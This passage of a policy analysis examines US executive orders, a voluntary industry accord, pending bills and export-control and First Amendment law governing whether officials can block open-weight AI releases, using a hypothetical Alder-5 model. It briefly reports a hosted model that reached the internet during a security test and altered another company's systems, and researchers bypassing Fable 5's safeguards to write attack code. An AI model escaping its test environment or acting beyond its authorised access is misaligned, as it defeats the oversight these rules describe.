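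## US federal testing and the bills that would allow a refusal

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The government tests some frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the programme leaves out open-weight models. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let an official stop a release. None had passed by early December 2026, and any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

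### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of cyber skills, so Alder-5's help with virology would not be a reason to cover it.

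A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Thirty days leaves little time for a malicious fine-tuning test.

The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing or publishing a model, though Congress could still create one by law. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained on the day of the signing that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has defended the voluntary approach, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within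 48 hours (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*).

On 4 August, officials privately presented the framework to AI companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the government's review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who uses it. The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

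Because of the exclusion, the framework would oddly cover a hosted model that its developer can withdraw but exempt a similar open-weight model that the developer cannot withdraw. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. The framework would cover that model but not the next version, 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to publish.

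MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared restrictions on Chinese open models. Another reason is that Chinese companies have little incentive to volunteer for American tests. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The lack of incentive does not explain why the framework also leaves out Meta.

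A common objection to testing open models is that users can remove whatever safeguards the government has checked. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from hosted models too, but a host can close the account of anyone who does so. A better answer is to test a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Some developers of open models wanted to be included. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that they were unsure whether they could submit a model, and that some feared losing customers to companies whose models the government had reviewed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the framework's secrecy put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage.

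The exclusion may not be permanent. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. The White House later told WIRED that open models would be included once they reached frontier capability. As of early December, there was no public sign that they had been included, although outsiders would find it hard to tell while the text remains secret.

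Even if the framework covered open weights, a developer could decline to take part, or could release the model on day 31 regardless of what the reviewers found. MacCarthy calls the programme "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate may face export controls or other intervention. Such pressure might work on Meta or Nvidia, but the threat of sanctions in July did not stop Moonshot.

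### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results.

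The accord probably covers open-weight models, at least until their release. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" and make no exception for companies that publish weights. This matters most for Meta and for Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models. Either company can monitor a model on its own servers but cannot keep the accord's promise to monitor deployment for copies that other people run.

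CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the companies and the administration agreed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

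Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is not a law and establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Under the accord, an auditor might discover that Nvidia had skipped a malicious fine-tuning test, but only if Nvidia's own standards required one. The accord also gives nobody outside the company the power to hold back a release. Thinking Machines, Moonshot and Z.AI did not sign it.

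### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Three bills before the House of Representatives would go further than the framework or the accord.

| Bill | Who could refuse | On what ground | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Expressly covered |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats | Probably covered, since review comes before "initial release" |
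| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Risk of catastrophic harm | Rarely covered, because of a revenue test |

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. This power has no revenue test, so it would cover even a small company like Alder if its model exceeded the threshold.

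The bill defines deployment as SB 53 does, so publishing weights counts as deployment. It also closes a gap in SB 53 by requiring a developer to publish a new report after a "substantial modification". The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example. Moonshot would therefore have had to report on Kimi K3 when it opened hosted access and again when it published the weights, if the model was above the threshold.

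To issue an order, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" of harm on the same scale as in SB 53. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and the risk need only be foreseeable and material. The Secretary could therefore act against a model that was about to be published even if nobody was yet planning an attack with it.

For Alder-5, the result might depend on the date. The bill counts help with a biological weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". In June, people could already download a comparable rival, so Alder's lawyers would argue that such help was publicly available. The government would cite another clause that, like SB 53, does not excuse information people can get only from AI models. The government has the better argument, but a court would have to decide whether the bill sets an absolute standard or a marginal one.

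The Secretary could quickly issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer if the danger is too imminent. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. No court could lift the order during that time, except on constitutional grounds such as the First Amendment. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

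Acting before hearing the arguments makes sense because released weights cannot be recalled, but it seriously burdens a developer whose model turns out to be safe. Moonshot and Z.AI launched Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 within a month of each other, so a 45-day delay could erase much of a company's lead.

The sanctions are much stronger than those in California or the EU. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Fines would have a limited effect on a company as small as Alder, but executives could also face up to 10 years in prison for a wilful violation. If the Attorney General showed that Alder was about to violate an order, a court would have to issue an injunction.

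An order also binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer. This might include a site that agreed to host the file. By default, the order extends to fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded a copy and was acting alone.

The bill's main weakness as a gate is that, like SB 53, it lets a developer publish its report at the moment of release. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Alder would have no such assessor, so Commerce might learn about the virology score only from the report published with the weights.

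The bill does more than SB 53 to control what companies promise in their safety frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks of large developers, meaning companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The US Attorney General could ask a court to order such a developer to follow its framework. If a large developer had promised not to publish any model scoring 60 or more, a judge could enforce that promise before the company uploaded such a model.

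### What the states and the President would lose

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would displace much of the state law on frontier models. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the ban targets. States also could not require certification or other outside approval before a model's release, which rules out one obvious design for a state gate. Laws that apply to businesses in general would survive, so California could probably continue its public nuisance case against OpenAI.

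The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The President could not use export controls for that purpose, for example. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but any emergency restriction would depend on one Secretary's willingness to act.

Preemption, the displacement of state law, has divided the bill's potential supporters from the start. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preempt only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The text of that version has not yet appeared.

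### Alder-5 under the American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act would come closer to a permanent gate, because it would require a review before a covered model's release even if nobody had raised a concern. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

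Suppose the law is in force, the regulations cover Alder-5, and Alder hands the model to the NSA on 1 March. The agency has 30 days, until 31 March. It retrains the model as an attacker would and confirms Alder's virology score.

Release would then generally depend on whether Alder implemented the NSA's recommendations. If the agency recommended training the model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, Alder could comply and publish, but users could then remove the refusals. Recommending that Alder filter its training data and train a new model would be more effective but might delay the release by months. The NSA could also recommend keeping Alder-5 as a hosted model. If the final law allowed that recommendation, the agency would have the power to refuse an open release. If it allowed only recommendations about safeguards, Alder could argue that it was entitled to publish after adding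 them.

Now suppose the reviewers fall behind because two larger companies submitted models in February, the agency has too few virology specialists, and the retraining takes longer than planned. On 31 March, the NSA uses the bill's 30-day extension, which moves the deadline to 30 April. The review is still unfinished that evening. The bill permits deployment when the government misses its deadline, so Alder can publish the weights on 1 May, even if the incomplete results look alarming.

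Allowing release after a missed review deadline would be a reasonable compromise for a hosted model. The developer would not have to wait indefinitely for a slow agency, and it could still fix or withdraw the model if the review later found a danger. For an open-weight model, the same rule could let a staffing shortage lead to a release that cannot be reversed. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, officials could stop a model by never finishing the review. Congress could allow hosting after a missed deadline but require the weights to stay private until the NSA reached a decision.

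An emergency order could also cover the gap. If the FRONTIER Act were in force as well, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the release on 30 April based on the incomplete results. But Congress would have to reconcile the two bills first, because the FRONTIER Act allows only Commerce to restrict models over an imminent catastrophic risk, which could make an NSA refusal on that ground unenforceable.

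Staged releases could also let a developer publish weights without a second review. Alder might submit Alder-5 for hosted access only, pass the review, and decide in June to publish the weights. The American AI Security Act requires another review after "substantial modifications", but Alder would say that the file had not changed. The Commerce Department could prevent this by adopting the FRONTIER Act's definition, under which publishing the weights can be a substantial modification.

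### Shutdown powers and other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act suits open-weight models poorly. Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. An open-weight developer can keep that ability only for models running on its own servers, as California's legislators recognised when they narrowed the shutdown rule in SB 1047.

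Lieu's bill would cover few new releases anyway. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly launched model has no earnings from the previous year, and free downloads bring in nothing directly. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but Alder could publish a new model without ever being subject to such an order.

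Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, published an outline of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also create emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement does not specify which official would hold that authority or how the bill would treat open weights. Immediate danger could be hard to show before a model's weights are published, because the harm might come months later, when it would be too late to stop the release.

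Anthropic's own draft bill differs in requiring the Commerce Department to seek a court order. Court review would protect developers against a politically motivated refusal, but the government might not have time for it before a same-day release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's leading models are hosted, so a rule that held back open-weight competitors could benefit the company commercially.

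An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with the programme's requirements, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Those requirements include handing over detailed information about training and model architecture. The ban therefore doesn't seem to apply to a developer that complies but gets a bad result.

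### Testing without a veto

Supporters of open models have a serious case against all these powers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open-weight models help the long-term development of AI and strengthen its security. The Hugging Face team, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack. Companies can adapt open models cheaply and avoid depending on a few large suppliers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of Chinese competition. An American gate could also push users towards Chinese models that no American agency had approved.

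This side has its own bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed giving developers antitrust protection in return for having their open models evaluated before release. The protection would be useful because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their aim is safety.

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an exemption of this kind in June. His amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let companies share information about AI security risks. It would also let them coordinate on delaying or limiting releases, provided they made a written submission beforehand.

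Alder and its closest competitor could use such protection in March. They could retrain each other's models, compare the results and agree that neither would publish for six months. The delay would keep the competitor's May release from making Alder's acceptable under a marginal standard. The retraining would also produce better evidence, since both models would go through the same attack.

But the arrangement would work only if both companies wanted it. The competitor could refuse to join, and a Chinese developer with no American business would gain nothing from protection against American antitrust law. Alder could also ignore the evaluation results and publish anyway if it was willing to give up the protection. The Manhattan Institute's plan would therefore probably lead to more tested releases, which current federal policy does not do for open weights, but it would not create a binding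 gate.

### Prospects in the Congress that sits from January 2027

The AI Kill Switch Act has the best-placed sponsor, Ted Lieu of California. House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, have elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November. If it does not pass, he would be in a strong position to reintroduce it. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and has said he would reject federal standards that stop states from going further.

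That makes the FRONTIER Act unlikely to return in its original form. Trahan's revised version has a better chance with Democrats, but Broadband Breakfast notes that it is unclear whether Obernolte, the bill's main Republican sponsor, will continue to support it. The emergency power may still survive in some form, since the SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act contain similar powers.

The American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees less than two months before the end of the term, so it will almost certainly have to be reintroduced. Gottheimer wants the next Congress to begin with national security and critical infrastructure, which could help a bill built around the NSA. But mandatory review before release conflicts more directly with Trump's June order than the other proposals do. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, and its sponsors are seeking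 comments before they write the full text, so its prospects won't be clear until 2027. S. 2938 has been pending since 2025 and looks the least likely of these bills to advance in its present form.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act fits the administration's support for American open models, but a Democratic House may want testing requirements in exchange. The Manhattan Institute's proposal could supply them. Congress could also attach an antitrust exemption to almost any of the other bills.

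Any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. He has so far rejected licensing, but the accord he signed in September includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Those steps are internal controls and audits. A law limited to them would be the easiest for Trump to accept, and developers would still decide whether to publish weights.

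## Export controls and free-speech limits on publishing weights

While Congress debates new powers, the Commerce Department has already used existing export controls to take AI models off the market. In June 2026, ten days after President Trump's order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, the department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models within hours. Both were hosted models, and stopping an open-weight release in the same way would be harder, because export rules exempt published technology and the First Amendment's protection of free speech makes American courts suspicious of any requirement for a licence to publish.

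### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software and technology leave the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a chip design.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exporting to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, a "deemed export". An American company that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office has therefore exported them to India, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident.

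BIS usually publishes a list of items that need a licence. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, these controls no longer apply to unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on an open website. If BIS controlled Alder-5's weights, Alder would need an export licence to send them to one laboratory in Canada but apparently not to publish them for the whole world. There is some logic to this, since a foreign government can read anything public anyway. OpenAI's gpt-oss easily qualifies as published, but weights released under a licence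 that stops users from passing them on might not.

The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce gun parts. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, posting encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach can itself count as an export. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of the most capable models.

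### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed its safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating attacks. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration on Thursday.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Miami Herald. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities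 that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the Amazon technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The dispute was about marginal risk, but Commerce had published no standard for judging it.

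The restriction ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, that let listed organisations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted in July that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

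The order received very little outside scrutiny during those 18 days. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no review was required. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, so the court never decided whether the letter was lawful.

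### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second ground does not easily explain why the order also covered all Canadians and Danes.

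The larger difficulty is that nothing obvious leaves the country when a user in Toronto sends a question and receives an answer, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not release technology. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

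The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could argue that users can also extract a model's abilities through distillation, by collecting enough of its answers to train a rival. But this takes more work than reconstructing source code, so it would be strange to treat it as a release.

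Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for Commerce, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Working attack code might qualify. This argument supports blocking dangerous answers. To justify banning the whole model, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. The critics therefore have the stronger case on hosted access, although Anthropic complied.

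The definition of an export is much less of an obstacle to controlling weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because anyone who receives them has the technology itself.

### If Alder received the same letter

Suppose a developer, Alder, plans to publish the weights of its Alder-5 model on Friday, and the US Commerce Department learns of the model's virology score on Wednesday. That afternoon, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence before any foreign person can receive the weights. Foreigners could download them from any public website, so in practice Alder would have to withhold them from the public.

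A wilful violation of the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison, which is enough to make a small company hesitate. Alder's chief executive would probably take that more seriously than SB 53's $1 million penalty.

Alder's lawyers would rely on the published-technology exclusion. They would argue that the upload makes the weights public and so frees them from the rules, and that the exclusion would mean little if a developer needed a licence to use it. Commerce would answer that the weights were still unpublished when Alder sent them to the website. The exclusion's wording gives Commerce some support, because it covers technology that "has been made available to the public". Past practice favours Alder. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) covered technology that "has been or will be published", and BIS said in 2025 that it generally did not require licences for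 open weights. A letter to one company probably cannot override an exclusion in BIS's own regulations.

Alder might still obey the letter while it asked a court for a ruling, since its executives would risk prison if they ignored the letter and the court upheld it. A legally weak letter could therefore delay a release for weeks. But it would work only if Commerce heard about the model before the upload, and Amazon's warning in June came after Fable 5 was on sale.

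Export controls also do not cover domestic transfers. Alder could give copies to verified Americans without a licence, and any of them could misuse the model or leak it. Just Security objects more broadly that controls on open models do little about domestic misuse.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department had written a rule specifically for weights a year and a half earlier, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of closed models abroad if training had used more than 10^26 operations. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 listed partner countries and territories could receive the weights in most countries without a licence if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for other companies outside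 those places. Users abroad could still use the models through an API.

The rule exempted published weights of any size because BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. BIS also found that the benefits to small companies, translators and safety researchers outweighed the risks "for now". A company could fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within set limits.

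Under these exemptions, a developer would probably have been refused a licence to send a powerful model's weights to a Brazilian company in Brazil, but it could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights for everyone. BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models, much as it would under a marginal standard.

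The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of non-enforcement, and Tech Policy Press treats the control on weights as existing but unenforced. Whether the rule was rescinded or only left unenforced hardly matters to an open-weight developer, because it would not have stopped publication either way.

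BIS's factual reasons for the exemption have weakened. By July 2026, Chinese open models were months behind the American frontier, according to the National Law Review article. BIS could reasonably drop the exemption for the most capable models in a new rule, but it would have to explain why publishing weights no longer ends export control over them.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoint for the weights themselves is before the upload, while one company still holds the file. BIS can also control private transfers to foreign partners, which the exclusion does not protect. Chip controls act even earlier by limiting who can train or run a large model, but they don't let anyone refuse a particular release.

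### Whether weights are speech

Even if Commerce rewrote its exclusion, Alder could argue that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring a licence to publish. That argument depends first on whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when people needed a licence to post strong encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish one he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the licensing rule as it applied to Bernstein. But the full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide.

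A second appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. The decision still stands, but the court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rule was constitutional.

Weights are a harder case because people don't read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers to learn its engineers' ideas. Weights are like object code in this way, and the Bernstein panel expressly left open whether object code is protected speech. Alder could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them and check the researchers' results. It could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. A court might well give weights some protection, especially if a university published them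 with a paper, but it might also put heavy emphasis on what the file can do.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for Congress, because adding the protections would be much less of a burden than having a court strike down the whole system.

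### Whether a licence is a prior restraint

A prior restraint blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. If weights are speech, a binding gate is almost certainly a prior restraint, since its purpose is to refuse publication in advance. Liability after release would be easier to defend in court.

The government could cite *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge thought wrongly allowing publication could do irreparable harm, which is also the main argument for a gate on weights. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. If Alder's competitor released its model while Alder was in court, the government could end up dropping its case against Alder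 for the same reason.

Prior restraints can survive a constitutional challenge if they come with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a film censor to hold back a film only for a short, fixed period. The censor then had to go to court, justify a ban and get a prompt decision. The Bernstein panel faulted the encryption rules because they gave officials wide discretion without a firm deadline or judicial review. The June letter has similar defects. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, points out that the agreement ending the controls also included no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

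The government would try to avoid these requirements by arguing that its rule regulates what weights do, not the ideas they express. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require every Freedman safeguard for permits that ignore the content of speech, but it still required clear standards and access to a court.

### How closely a court would examine the refusal

Judges would next have to decide how much justification to demand. If weights are not speech, the government needs only a rational reason for the rule. If they are speech and the rule targets their content, strict scrutiny requires the government to show a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to protect it. If they are speech but the rule applies regardless of content, intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

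Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely standard for weights. The Junger court pointed towards it because encryption code is functional as well as expressive. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial judge applied that standard and upheld a ban on exporting encryption code on a disk, although anyone could export a book containing the same code. By that reasoning, the government could let Alder publish a paper describing its model but bar it from releasing the weights.

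The choice of trigger could change how strictly courts review the rule. A threshold of 10^26 operations looks neutral because it doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, but it would catch many harmless models. A limit on virology scores would identify dangerous models much better, but Alder would argue that it punishes a model for the information it conveys, which would call for strict scrutiny. Congress could reduce this problem by using the compute threshold to decide which models must wait for testing, and measured danger only to decide which ones to refuse.

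The government would also have to show that refusing the release would reduce the danger. In March, when Alder-5 scored 23 points above its best downloadable rival, the government would have good evidence. By June, with a rival only 2 points behind, Alder could argue that the refusal restricts its speech and protects nobody. An absolute standard that ignores rival models would be simpler to apply but harder to defend in court.

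### The gate most likely to survive

A statute with prompt court review looks like the safest of the available forms. It would cover only models above a computing threshold and require notice when training ends. The authority could refuse publication only after finding in writing that a retrained version gives serious help, unavailable elsewhere, with mass-casualty attacks. It would then have to prove this to a judge, who could keep the weights private in the meantime. Alder could still offer hosted access and publish its research.

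The deadlines would be tight. In a 1971 case about photographs that customs had seized as obscene, the Supreme Court gave officials 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. A malicious fine-tuning test of a large model probably takes several weeks, so the agency would need to start testing before the developer was ready to publish. If the tests weren't finished by the deadline, the agency would have to persuade the judge with partial results or let the release go ahead.

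| Test | "Is informed" letter | New BIS regulation | Statute with court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whatever Commerce decides | A published threshold | A published threshold, then a finding of danger |
| Timing | Only if Commerce hears in time | Before any upload | Notice at the end of training |
| Outside review | None required | Licence review by officials | Government testing, then a judge |
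| Power to refuse | Doubtful for weights about to be published | Yes, if the 2018 Act allows it | Yes, with the judge's approval |
| Sanction | Up to 20 years in prison | The same | Set by Congress |
| Reach | The company named | American exporters, and perhaps users of American technology abroad | American developers and hosting sites |
| Prospects in court | Poor | Uncertain | Best of the three |

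A new BIS regulation would be quicker, because the 2018 Act exempts such rules from the usual public consultation, and BIS could model it on the exceptions for encryption and gun files. But Congress wrote the Act to control exports, and this rule would in practice also stop Americans from publishing to each other.

The ranking of the three is fairly safe, since courts have long preferred clear standards and quick review. It is much less certain that even the best of them would survive a court challenge, because no court is known to have decided whether publishing weights is protected speech. Similar disputes have tended to end early. The government changed the encryption rules while Bernstein and Karn were still in court, and Legion dropped its suit when Fable 5 returned. In a long dispute over gun files, the government argued that the constitutional claims had become moot because the State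 Department no longer regulated the files (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, W.D. Tex. 2023). A developer could therefore lose several months to an unlawful order and never get a ruling on it.

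## China's control over its own developers

The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which cannot rely on a court to strike down a licensing rule as a restraint on speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government could stop them from releasing weights, by law or other means. Until recently, it had no published rule designed for that purpose. Since 16 October 2026, developers have had to register exports of certain advanced AI technologies in advance, and a draft rule would require licences. Licences for open-source releases would be automatic, so the draft's effect on these releases would depend largely on whether officials could ever refuse one.

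### The 2023 rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

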